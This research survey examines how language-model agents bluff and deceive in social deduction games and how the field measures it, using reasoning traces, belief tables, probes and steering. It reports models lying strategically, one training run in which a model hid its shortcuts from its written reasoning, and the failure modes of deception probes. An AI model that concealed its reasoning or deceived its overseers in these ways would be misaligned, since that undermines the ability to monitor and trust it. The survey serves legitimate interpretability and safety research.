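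A truthful and accurate answer would pass the tests of attribution and accuracy without showing that the belief played any part in the bluff. The question makes the model consider what another player thinks, perhaps for the first time in the game. If a copy of Player 3 correctly answers that Player 1 trusts Player 4, the model can work this out from the conversation when asked, but the original Player 3 may have made its counter-claim without doing so. Comparing the answers with the model's activations could help reveal a cover story, but even a belief present in the activations may not have influenced what the player said.

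## Changing the reasoning and watching the play

To find out whether a belief plays any part in a bluff, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the play changes with it. If reasoning about beliefs drives the bluff, adding such reasoning should make bluffs more successful and removing it should make them less so. Altering the belief should change the action in the direction that the new belief calls for. (Related experiments alter a poker-playing model's memory, or a model's activations.)

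A better win rate doesn't by itself show that tracking the villagers' suspicions helps a model bluff, because writing about them in a private paragraph can help in other ways. A language model computes as it writes, so writing any text before the answer lets it do more computation. The paragraph also gives the model somewhere to put secrets that it might otherwise reveal. Neither benefit depends on what the paragraph says about the villagers. A good control would be a paragraph of the same length and form with the beliefs shuffled, so that Player 1's suspicions appear under Player 2's name. If the model bluffs just as well with shuffled beliefs, the beliefs don't explain the improvement.

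### Recursive Contemplation: a draft, a question and a second draft

Early Avalon agents often gave themselves away. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, show a model playing Merlin that objects to a proposed team by announcing that it is Merlin and that the team contains an evil player. After that, the Assassin knows whom to name. To prevent such slips, Wang and colleagues designed Recursive Contemplation, or ReCon, which takes the model through five steps whenever it speaks:

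1. Guess the other players' roles from the game so far, starting from the previous guesses.
2. Write a private thought that uses these guesses.
3. Draft a public statement.
4. Consider how players in each of the other roles, good and evil, would perceive the draft.
5. Rewrite the thought and the statement. The other players receive only the rewritten statement.

Step 1 produces first-order beliefs. Step 4 requires a prediction of a statement's effect, which is closer to what a bluffer needs, but the prediction is about roles in general, not what a particular player believes at that moment.

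Wang and colleagues compared ReCon with chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs the model to reason step by step before it answers. They used ChatGPT and Claude 2, and also tested ReCon with parts of the method removed. Each removal lowered the win rate. For the Resistance, the questions about other minds in steps 1 and 4 made a notable difference. For the spies, who do most of the bluffing, the whole revision stage (steps 4 and 5) mattered more than those questions did. A second draft can help a spy even without reasoning about what the listeners think, because it gives the model another chance to remove any mention of its role.

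With chain-of-thought prompting on both sides, the Resistance won 15.0% of games and the spies 85.0%. With ReCon on both sides, the paper gives 19.4% and 70.6%, which add up to 90%, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Either way, the Resistance won a larger share of games with ReCon.

Win rates also changed when only the style of the text changed. Asking the model to speak more like a human lowered ReCon's success rate from 83.3% to 77.8%, and asking it to think like one as well lowered it to 70.0%. Wording can therefore change the win rate by this much even when the model is still asked the same questions about other players.

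Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare more than 2,300 responses written for Resistance players. Removing the questions about other minds from the full method made the responses worse on all six criteria, including how well they concealed private information. But in a version without the revision stage, guessing the other players' roles seems to have made concealment worse. The model may have talked about its guesses, which Merlin has to avoid.

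### MultiMind: choosing words to lower suspicion

ReCon uses the language model itself to estimate what its listeners think. *MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate program that outputs the estimates as numbers. The game is One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which has a single night, three rounds of discussion and one vote. One of the five players is the werewolf, and the village wins if the werewolf is among the players with the most votes.

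The system first reduces each statement to a simple form, such as "Player 2 suspects Player 4" or "Player 2 accuses Player 4 of being the werewolf". A small neural network reads the sequence of these statements and fills in a table B, in which B[j, i] is the estimated probability that player j believes player i is the werewolf. For player i, the planning program then looks for the statements that minimize

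Σ B[j, i], summed over all the other players j.

For example, the network might predict that after a flat denial, the four other players' suspicion of the player would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 1.2. If it predicts a total of 0.9 after an accusation against Player 2, the program ranks the accusation higher. The program tries combinations of up to three such statements, along with a facial expression and a tone of voice, and a language model turns the best combination into ordinary speech.

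The program uses these second-order beliefs to choose its words. Zhang and colleagues ran 5,300 games between language models, asked every player after each speech whom they suspected, and trained the network on the answers. For games with people, they trained it further on recordings of 199 human games.

In 400 games with randomly mixed agents, MultiMind won 70.9% of its games as the werewolf and received 1.05 votes on average. The other four kinds of agent won between 57.5% and 67.1% and averaged between 1.20 and 1.44 votes. MultiMind played only 86 games as the werewolf, so its lead over the next best agent could easily be due to chance.

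To find out what the parts contribute, the researchers varied how the planner searches and how long, with 50 games per setting on each side:

| Planner | Wins as werewolf | Wins as village |
|---|---|---|
| Full search, 1,000 tries | 84% | 50% |
| Full search, 500 tries | 84% | 48% |
| Full search, 200 tries | 76% | 26% |
| Random search, 500 tries | 76% | 38% |
| Depth-first search, 500 tries | 68% | 20% |

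All these planners try to lower the same predicted suspicion. Searching with 500 tries worked better than with 200, which suggests the predictions have some value, since searching harder for statements that score well on worthless predictions shouldn't help. The village's improvement from 26% to 48% is hard to attribute to chance, but the werewolf's is only four games out of 50. Average votes against the werewolf also fell, from 1.12 to 0.92.

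Every version tested uses the belief table, so the experiment doesn't show how much of MultiMind's advantage comes from it. Even the random planner picks whichever of its 500 tries has the lowest predicted suspicion. In one version, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated the beliefs instead of the small network. With 200 tries, this version won 78% of games as the werewolf, compared with 76% for the network, but took more than ten minutes to plan a turn instead of about four seconds. A general language model can apparently supply usable estimates when software requests them and uses them to plan. This result doesn't show whether a model playing alone would do both steps itself.

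### Belief tables supplied from outside

An experimenter can also give the model somebody else's conclusions and see whether it uses them. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* does this in nine-player Werewolf, with a DeepSeek model playing every role. The roles are three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a hunter and a witch who can poison one player. For each player, software keeps a table of probabilities for everybody else's roles, based only on what that player could know.

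The software updates a probability b after each event by adding to its log-odds:

log-odds(new b) = log-odds(old b) + weight × direction × credibility

The weight depends on the kind of event, the direction depends on whether the event makes the role more or less likely, and the credibility depends on how much the player trusts the source. At the start, a villager gives every other player a 3/8 chance of being a werewolf. With an illustrative weight of 1, an accusation raises that to 57% if the source's credibility is 0.8, but only to 42% if it is 0.2. The players receive a summary of their table, with instructions to treat it as a subjective signal.

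The researchers ran 200 games with the tables and 200 without, using the same random seeds. The village won 39.0% of games with the tables and 20.5% without them. Of the 200 pairs of games with the same seed, the village won only with the tables in 58 and only without them in 21, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

The obvious explanation is that the tables improved the villagers' judgment and the villagers acted on it. But only about 21% of actions matched the table's top suspect. The researchers also ran games in which just one side received the tables:

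| Who received the tables | Games | Village wins | Actions matching the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | – |
| Everybody | 200 | 39.0% | 20.7% |
| Village only | 150 | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9.2% |

Villagers may still have used the tables despite the 21% match. That figure pools both sides, and a werewolf's table correctly lists its partners as the top suspects, even though the werewolf has little reason to attack them. When only the village had tables, the match was 37%. A table can also influence a player who doesn't follow its top recommendation, for example by making them less likely to vote for somebody who looks innocent.

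The village's win rate rose by 4.8 points (about one standard error) when only the village had the tables, and by 10.8 points (a little over two standard errors) when only the werewolves had them. The difference between these gains is only about one standard error, so their order could be due to chance. But better judgment on the village's part can't explain why it did better when only the werewolves had the tables. If the tables worked by improving their holders' judgment, most of the gain should have appeared when only the village had them, and giving them only to the werewolves should have left the village no better off, and perhaps worse.

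Perhaps a section about suspected werewolves disrupts the play of a model that has already been told who the werewolves are. It might make the model play more cautiously or focus more on its own partners. Either effect could occur even if the probabilities were wrong. The comparison group's prompt also kept the structure designed for the tables but left out their content, so part of the gap may come from that prompt working badly without it.

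The witch's behavior shows why the effect is hard to interpret. Without the tables, she used her poison in 29 of 200 games, and 22 of her victims were on her own side. With them, she used it in 11 games, and four victims were on her side. She poisoned seven werewolves in both cases, so the whole improvement came from using the poison less often. The tables may have steered her away from innocent players. The many middling probabilities in the prompt may also have made her more hesitant in general, which helps when most of her targets are on her own side.

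In another test, the researchers told players more forcefully to act on the top suspect in the tables. The share of choices that matched that suspect rose only from 25% to 28%. The village won 36.2% of 80 games instead of 41.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Because the instruction barely changed what the players did, the test can't show whether following the tables would have helped.

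The researchers propose next testing a version with shuffled tables and a prompt written from the start without any tables. If shuffled tables raised the village's win rate as much as the original ones, the tables' content would be irrelevant. Even a clear result would concern only first-order beliefs, because the tables describe roles, not what one player thinks another believes.

Better beliefs help when software forces the player to act on them. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes GRAIL, an Avalon player that plays only for the Resistance. A probability model trained on more than 100,000 human games estimates how likely each player is to be a spy. The language model reads the chat and can only nudge each estimate up or down. GRAIL then approves a team only if every member is more likely to be loyal than a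 spy.

With GPT-4.1 handling the language, teams of four GRAIL players won 75% of games on average against four kinds of opponents. ReCon teams using the same model won 43%. Rahimirad and colleagues also replaced ReCon players with GRAIL players one at a time, against two of those opponents. The win rate rose from 20% with no GRAIL players to 23% with one, 43% with two, 65% with three and 68% with four. A rule connects GRAIL players' beliefs to their votes, so the beliefs certainly affect the votes. The Werewolf players with belief tables had no such rule, and their designers couldn't tell what the model did with the numbers.

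### Requiring the reasoning or leaving it out

Experiments that switch the written reasoning on or off have had mixed results on whether it helps. In the five-player version of the board game Secret Hitler, three liberals play against a fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If they are elected, the president secretly draws three policy cards and discards one, and the chancellor enacts one of the other two. A fascist president can therefore discard a liberal card, pass on two fascist ones, and claim to have drawn only fascist cards. The fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three are in place.

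In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) compared a plain prompt with versions that added chain-of-thought reasoning, a private memory, role advice or a strategy guide. Neither the reasoning nor the memory improved performance, and win rates in the fascist roles were up to 23.2% lower. Bauer observes that chain-of-thought reasoning can leak information, which hurts players with something to hide.

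The result is limited evidence about bluffing in speech, because the models reasoned before moves such as votes and policy choices but not before writing chat messages. A fascist could reason about which card to discard, but then had to explain the discard without reasoning further. If reasoning helps a player choose a convincing story, it had little opportunity to do so in this experiment.

Another comparison in the same study suggests that training matters more than the prompt. Llama 3.3, which was not specifically trained to reason, won 33.3% of its games as the fascist, while a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason won 59.3%. Both models had the prompt's reasoning and memory fields. Each model played at least 100 games with randomly assigned roles, so each percentage may be based on only a few dozen games. The extra training could also have improved many skills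 besides reasoning about beliefs.

The same two models won 84.6% and 97.0% of their games as Hitler. Hitler and the fascist are on the same side, so the gap between their win rates must come from what each has to do. Bauer explains that Hitler's best strategy is to act like the most agreeable liberal at the table, which language models have learned to do anyway. A model can therefore do very well in a hidden role by behaving as usual, without reasoning about what the others suspect.

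*Impact of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Strategic Behaviour Enhancement* (2026) reports the opposite result. Five language models played Intruder, a game in which players give one-word hints about a secret word and try to conceal their identities. The models had to write out their reasoning before every hint and vote. According to the study, they played better and more coherently this way than when they answered directly.

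The two findings are compatible. In Intruder, the reasoning comes before the hint, so it can shape the public statement. A model that must answer immediately with one word also has almost no room to work anything out, so any preliminary text could help it a great deal. The improvement doesn't show that thinking about the other players' beliefs helped, because there was no comparison with reasoning that ignores those players. Every player was also a copy of the same model, so some of the improvement may be in finding the intruder.

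### The player who wants to lose the vote

Researchers can change what the players want without changing the reasoning in the prompt. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote them out, an incentive similar to the earlier bonus for being voted out. When the Jester wins, both the village and the werewolves lose. The other nine players are six villagers, a doctor and two werewolves.

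The Jester should change how the werewolves vote. In ordinary Werewolf, they can join a vote against any suspicious player who isn't their partner. With a Jester in the game, that player may be trying to get voted out, and the werewolves are best placed to realize this because they know who the real werewolves are. Suppose the Jester acts suspiciously 80% of the time and each of the seven players on the village's side does so 10% of the time. If a werewolf sees someone other than its partner acting suspiciously, the probability that this player is the Jester is 0.8 / (0.8 + 7 × 0.1), or 53%. Voting that player out would be more likely than not to lose the werewolves the game at once.

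Mittal ran 20 games each with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3, all much weaker than the models of late 2026. The prompts included a warning not to vote somebody out just for looking suspicious, because that player might be the Jester. GPT-4.1's werewolves still voted for the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, Llama's in 30% to 40% and DeepSeek's in 20% to 30%. Overall, the Jester won 55% of the games, the village 37% and the werewolves 8%.

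Each player kept the same name and role throughout a batch of games, so Mittal reran the GPT-4.1 games with roles shuffled. The pattern held, and when the Jester had notes from earlier games, the werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 93% of games.

This looks like a failure of the control test, since the incentives changed and the werewolves kept voting as before. Confirming it would require knowing how often they vote for the most suspicious outsider when there is no Jester. If they do so in 90% of ordinary games and 65% of games with a Jester, they are responding to the change, though not enough. Mittal ran 11 games without the Jester but reports only who won.

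The village won all 11 games without a Jester, compared with 35% of the matching games with one. Mittal concludes that GPT-4.1 does well only as long as suspicion points in one direction, and fails once it has to consider what a suspicious player wants. But random voting among the suspects can account for much of the drop. Suppose the villagers correctly narrow the suspects to the two werewolves and the Jester but can't tell them apart. If they vote them out in random order, they win only when the Jester comes last, which happens a third of the time (ignoring night kills), very close to the observed 35%. Villagers who reasoned perfectly about incentives might do little better unless the Jester's behavior differed recognizably from a werewolf's.

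Mittal addresses this by having DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished transcripts and name each player's role. It identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than guessing among the four roles. Mittal takes this to mean that the transcripts contain no clue to who the Jester is, though DeepSeek may have missed one. If there is none, the villagers' votes for the Jester were bad luck, and only the werewolves, with their private knowledge, had a good reason to vote differently.

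Mittal also counts it as self-sabotage when the werewolves kill the Jester at night. This is harder to accept, because a dead Jester can't win and the werewolves have given up only one night's kill.

When models play the Jester themselves, they easily adopt the reversed goal. In half of the games, the Jester could read lessons that the same model had written after earlier games. In one lesson, GPT-4.1 recommended accusing several players in quick succession to seem erratic. DeepSeek wrote that the Jester should vote against the consensus to look like a werewolf, but only once the main suspect is gone, because voting that way earlier might make it look like a villager. Here DeepSeek contrasts two impressions the same vote could make, which comes close to planning around a belief. Mittal found such contrasts in about 15% of DeepSeek's lessons, 5% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's.

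With the lessons, DeepSeek's Jester won seven games out of ten instead of three, and Llama's won six instead of four. GPT-4.1's won six instead of seven, but in the larger set of games with shuffled roles it improved from 62.5% to 93.3%. The lessons therefore seem to affect play, at least for GPT-4.1. But the lessons are general advice, and a Jester can follow "accuse several people quickly" without considering what any of them currently believes.

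It is also unclear how much skill the role requires. The other players found the Jester and the werewolves about equally suspicious, although the werewolves were trying to avoid suspicion. And the Jester is a familiar role from Mafia and the online game Town of Salem, so the models have probably read advice on how to play it. A less familiar incentive would test transfer better.

### When the trace leaves out the reason

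In some of these systems, the private text is bound to influence what the player says. ReCon puts the first draft into the prompt for the second, and Tanaka and colleagues' software writes the chat message from the highest-scoring thought. But private text can influence an action and still be unfaithful if it leaves out another consideration that affected the action.

In an Avalon example from Wang and colleagues, a model playing the spy Morgana proposes a team without her partner, the Assassin, to win the Resistance's trust. The model states this purpose in its trace with ReCon but not with chain-of-thought prompting. It may have had the motive in both cases, or it may have made up a plausible one with ReCon because it was prompted for more thoughts. Wang and colleagues consider the traces reliable because they consistently fit the players' interests, but a made-up justification would fit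 them too.

Experimenters can test faithfulness by cutting the trace off halfway, or inserting a false statement such as "Player 1 no longer trusts Player 4", and checking whether the action changes. They can also add information to the prompt that changes the action and check whether the trace mentions it. If an edit to the trace has no effect, the edited sentence probably wasn't needed for the action, although the model may also have detected the error and ignored it. Some changes in belief shouldn't affect the action anyway, as in the earlier example with the one-third threshold.

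Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

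The same thing could happen to a model playing a werewolf, although the shortcuts had nothing to do with party games. If developers penalized private sentences such as "I need the villagers to doubt Player 4", the model might stop writing them but keep making the false accusations. Its reasoning traces would then look like those of a player that never considers what the villagers believe.

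## What the model's internal states show

If training can remove talk of the villagers' doubts from a trace without changing the accusations, researchers need evidence from outside the trace. They can look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers, can recover much about a game's hidden facts, such as an opponent's card. Showing that the model acts on this information is harder, and researchers have not probed for what another player believes in these games.

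### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer every token (a word or part of a word) has its own list of numbers. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. For a yes-or-no fact such as "Player 2 is the werewolf", the formula is

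P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers run many games, record h at a chosen moment together with the true answer, and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit. The language model itself stays the same. A probe with thousands of weights can simply memorize its training games, so only its score on other games counts.

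A high probe score shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the fact. But the probe may have done some of the inference itself. If the activations stored only an opponent's past moves, a probe could add them up and arrive at the opponent's habits, even if the model never did so. The model may also carry information that it doesn't use. For example, its activations surely reflect what language the prompt is in, which has little to do with how it votes.

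Steering is a more direct test of whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Researchers add a multiple of w to the activations partway through the computation, which raises the probe's reading, and check whether the model then acts as if the fact were true. A failure is hard to interpret because the best direction for predicting a behavior can differ from the best direction for controlling it, as Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. A probe can therefore be a good detector even if steering with it fails, but the failure weakens any claim that the probe has found the cause of the behavior.

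### Hidden facts in three games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) is the most thorough study of this kind in games. It used three open models: Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (32 billion) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (20 billion).

In the repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model must infer from earlier rounds. The poker game is a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.

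The Chameleon is a social deduction game, played here with four players. Everyone sees a category, such as historical periods, and a list of 16 possible secret words. Every player except one, the chameleon, learns which word is the secret. Each player in turn says one word related to the secret, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping detection or, if caught, by guessing the secret word. Informed players therefore have to show that they know the word without giving it away, and the chameleon has to use the earlier clues to come up with a plausible one.

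Sobotka and colleagues trained their probes on activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses its action. They also asked the model in words what it believed about the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four of five cases: the opponent's strategy in a matrix game, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card, and the identity of the chameleon.

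The exception was the secret word, where the model's verbal answers were better. The researchers explain that, unlike cards, the words have no natural order, and that predicting them directly would have required a more powerful probe. They had also collected only one game per word, so a trained classifier would have had no examples of the words in the test games. They instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's own internal representation of each of the 16 words. This method involves no training on the task, so it may have missed information that the model had.

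The other four comparisons favor the probes somewhat, because the researchers trained them on hundreds or thousands of finished games labeled with the correct answers, while the model answered without such feedback. In poker, a probe could learn how these particular models tend to bet with high cards, and some of its advantage would then come from its training.

To check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt, such as payoffs and past moves. It estimated the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past moves, almost as well as the probe did. It predicted the equilibrium no better than chance, while the probe did much better, so Llama's activations contain more than a copy of the game's history. The researchers ran this check only on the matrix games, so the results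 for poker and The Chameleon are less secure.

They also define "internal belief" more narrowly than the term suggests, as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can extract. They state that this definition doesn't assume the model uses the estimate.

### Updating on new evidence

A player should also revise a belief by the right amount when it gets new evidence. In one version of the matrix games, the prompt describes two possible types of opponent. Suppose the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second plays it 63% of the time. If the opponent plays A in any round, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is the first type by the same factor, 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44. A player who thought the first type was 50% likely should lower that to 31% after seeing one A.

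Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely changes in the models' beliefs correlated with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. Internal beliefs started out much closer to Bayes' rule than verbal ones, but their correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's updates in the matrix games were about the right size at first but later too small.

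The activations may hold something like the share of rounds in which the opponent played A. A new move changes that share a lot in round 2 and very little in round 15, so a probe that relies on it will seem to underreact as the game goes on. The models also retained the opponent's moves unevenly. In Llama, a probe could quickly learn to read the first and most recent moves but took much longer to learn the middle ones. If the same holds in Werewolf, an accusation halfway through a long discussion could be represented less clearly in the activations than the opening one.

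GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, gave much more accurate verbal estimates, and their updates deteriorated more slowly. Nobody outside the companies can probe these models' internal states, so it is unclear whether their internal beliefs were more accurate than their verbal estimates.

### From the belief to the move

Suppose a probe indicates a 70% chance that the opponent will play A and a 30% chance of B. If playing A earns the model 2 points against an opponent who plays A and 9 against one who plays B, its expected score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1. If playing B earns 6 and 4 points in the same cases, its expected score is 5.4, so B is the best response. Sobotka and colleagues did this calculation for 1,000 matrix games and compared the results with the models' actual moves. The best response to the belief decoded by the probe would have earned more points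 in about 95% of games. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between choosing at random and playing perfectly. Acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

Much of what the researchers call a gap between belief and action may have nothing to do with beliefs. They drew every payoff at random, so in half of the games one action has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In those games the best response is the same for any belief, and a model that chooses the other action has misread the payoffs. The 95% also includes tiny gains, since a model that gives the worse action even a 1% probability loses a little on average. The conclusion still held when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action. A comparison with the best response to an uninformed 50–50 belief would show how much the decoded belief adds.

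Part of Llama's bad play came from a bias toward the letter A. When the best response was the action called A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was called B, the probabilities were much lower and more spread out. Listing B first didn't help.

The gap is also smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, playing the best response to its stated belief would have increased its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

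Adding the decoded belief to the prompt greatly changed the models' actions but did not consistently make those actions more profitable. As with the belief tables in Werewolf, it is unclear how the models used the information.

A model can also play well without a decodable belief about its opponent. In the hardest version of the two-type games, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, and the model had to work out how each type would play. Probes for the opponent's type were least accurate here, in some cases close to chance. Yet Llama chose the best response to the true type in 94% of these games, more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without first identifying the type. A model playing a werewolf could similarly respond well to what the villagers have said without representing what they believe.

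### What steering changed

In the steering experiments, Sobotka and colleagues first recorded how the model acts when a fact is true, such as when the opponent holds a high card and bets accordingly. They then pushed the model's activations toward that fact in a game where it was false, and checked whether the model's choices moved closer to the recorded ones. A push that didn't work would still bring them closer about half the time by chance.

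Steering brought the choices closer in around 70% of trials in the matrix games and in about 50% for gpt-oss in poker. The internal beliefs therefore have some influence on what the models do, at least in the matrix games, but that influence is weak and unreliable.

Steering toward a different secret word in The Chameleon also worked no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to how they built the steering direction. They had no trained probe for the word, so they used the same word codes that had predicted it poorly. The only steering result from a social deduction game is therefore nearly uninformative, and it doesn't show that a chameleon ignores its best guess at the word when it chooses a clue.

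The weak effects elsewhere have two possible explanations. The models may form an accurate belief but convert it into actions badly, or their actions may depend on a richer representation spread over many directions, of which the probe found only one. Sobotka and colleagues treat the second as one way the conversion could fail, since the model did not fully use the accurate information available to it. That is reasonable for explaining poor play. The difference matters more for deciding whether a bluff depends on a belief, because under the second explanation the model might rely heavily on a belief that the probe only partly captures.

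### A belief forming during the reasoning

All of these experiments examine a single moment before the model acts. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows a model's representation of its opponent from one sentence of a reasoning trace to the next. The model, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

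The opponent follows one of five simple programs: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, copy the model's last move (tit-for-tat), or cooperate until the model defects once and then defect forever (grim). The model sees the last ten rounds but not the program. After each sentence of the trace, the researchers stopped the model, asked which program it was facing and what it would do, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They asked the model about its beliefs rather than using probes, and the list of possible answers may suggest programs that the model hadn't considered.

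The results from 250 games compare the answers before any reasoning with those after the full trace:

| Opponent | Identified before | Identified after | Best action before | Best action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

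Identifying the opponent generally helped. The model could exploit an opponent that always cooperates once it recognized that strategy, and it cooperated with tit-for-tat mainly in the rounds where it identified that program. It rarely recognized the random opponent but still played well against it, because defecting is the best reply to random moves and the model tends to defect when it is unsure. Defecting is also the best reply to Grim once Grim has started defecting, though Grim only started because the model had defected.

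Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. When the model defects, tit-for-tat defects in return, and the ten visible rounds gradually fill with mutual defection. The opponent then looks like one that always defects, and may be indistinguishable from it. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying the opponent, it had favored the right identification earlier in the same trace. It expressed less and less doubt over the thirty rounds, whether it was right or wrong.

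The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its choice of action. In the median trace, the belief had settled 29% of the way through for an opponent that always defects and 88% of the way through for tit-for-tat, while the action settled at about 98%. For every opponent, changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the action better than the reverse. This fits a process in which the model identifies its opponent and then chooses an action. However, the order could also come from the format, since reasoning models learn to review the evidence before stating their answer.

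Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas missing from the trace. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a layer's activations make the model more likely to produce later. In one game against tit-for-tat, words such as "exploit" appeared in the lens 605 tokens before the model wrote anything similar. In 70.6% of rounds across all games, words about punishment appeared in the lens but not in the trace.

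This suggests that a trace can leave out considerations about an opponent, though the criterion for counting a word is loose. The word only has to be among the top 20 candidates at any one token of a long trace, and talk of punishment is common in writing about this game. Nobody tested whether removing the idea of punishment changed the model's play. The opponents are also programs of a line or two, which have patterns of play but no beliefs for the model to represent.

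### Reading deception in Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes to detect deception in their Among Us sandbox, using activations from the middle layer of Phi-4. They trained some probes on correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, and others on examples in which the model was instructed to be honest or dishonest.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive step a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on contrasting examples of honesty and dishonesty from outside the game scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. For deception, the score stayed above 0.95 when they removed the trace and applied the probe only to the deceptive statement, so the probe doesn't depend on the impostor having written down its plan nearby.

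They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many "features", each with an automatic label based on the text that activates it most. In Llama 3.3, a feature labeled as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with a score of 0.967, and one for acts of deception scored 0.851. A feature for contexts involving deception scored 0.182, meaning it was more active for crewmates.

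Steering with the best features did not make impostors honest. Weak steering left their play unchanged, and strong steering made them produce nonsense. In one example, an impostor declared "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY" and never chose a valid action. The researchers tried the settings by hand and reported no counts.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report the same problem in *The Secret Agenda*, which uses a game adapted from Secret Hitler. The prompt makes the model the secret leader of one faction, midway through a game, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In Llama 3.3, the researchers turned up or down more than 100 features that had been automatically labeled as related to deception, but the model kept lying. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the method could control a topic. The study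 is preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and the feature labels may be wrong.

### Intent, role or vocabulary

The probe's score of 0.99 for deception could come from detecting either the intention to deceive or the impostor role, because the deception label nearly coincides with being an impostor. The system prompt states the player's role, and the model's activations for every later word can carry that information, so removing the trace doesn't remove the role as long as the prompt stays. The lower score for lying fits both explanations equally well, since impostors sometimes tell the truth. The autoencoder features are ambiguous in the same way, because the researchers scored them directly on how well they distinguish impostors from crewmates.

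*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the role can matter. The researchers tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes did well when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that the role no longer revealed which answer was false. One probe, whose training closely resembles that of the sandbox's best probe, fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. Another fell only from 0.906 to 0.901, so the problem depends on the training examples.

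They also found that most of the probes did not separate truth from obedience. When the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it, the probes tended to rate the false answer as more honest. Obedience is unlikely to explain the Among Us result, since impostors and crewmates both follow their instructions. A new probe, trained partly on cases where the model was told to answer incorrectly, scored 0.976 when both answers were given under the same character.

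The researchers could run the same kind of test in Among Us by comparing impostors' honest statements with the same impostors' deceptive ones. If the probe detects only the role, its score should fall to about 0.5.

A third possibility is that the probe detects words associated with a role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that theirs might, and they noticed that it reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". Gupta and colleagues found that two similar deception probes often gave false alarms on text with no intent to deceive, including sarcasm, an actor rehearsing a deceptive line and a translator translating one. The sandbox probe failed to separate correct from incorrect answers to factual questions when there was no instruction to be dishonest, so it does not simply flag false sentences.

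There may also be no single internal state for a deception probe to detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes an experiment with Google's Gemma 2 in which probes built from descriptions of different kinds of deception fell into five clusters. The probes for evasion, forgery and white lies gave very similar readings, while the one for counterfeiting differed from the others.

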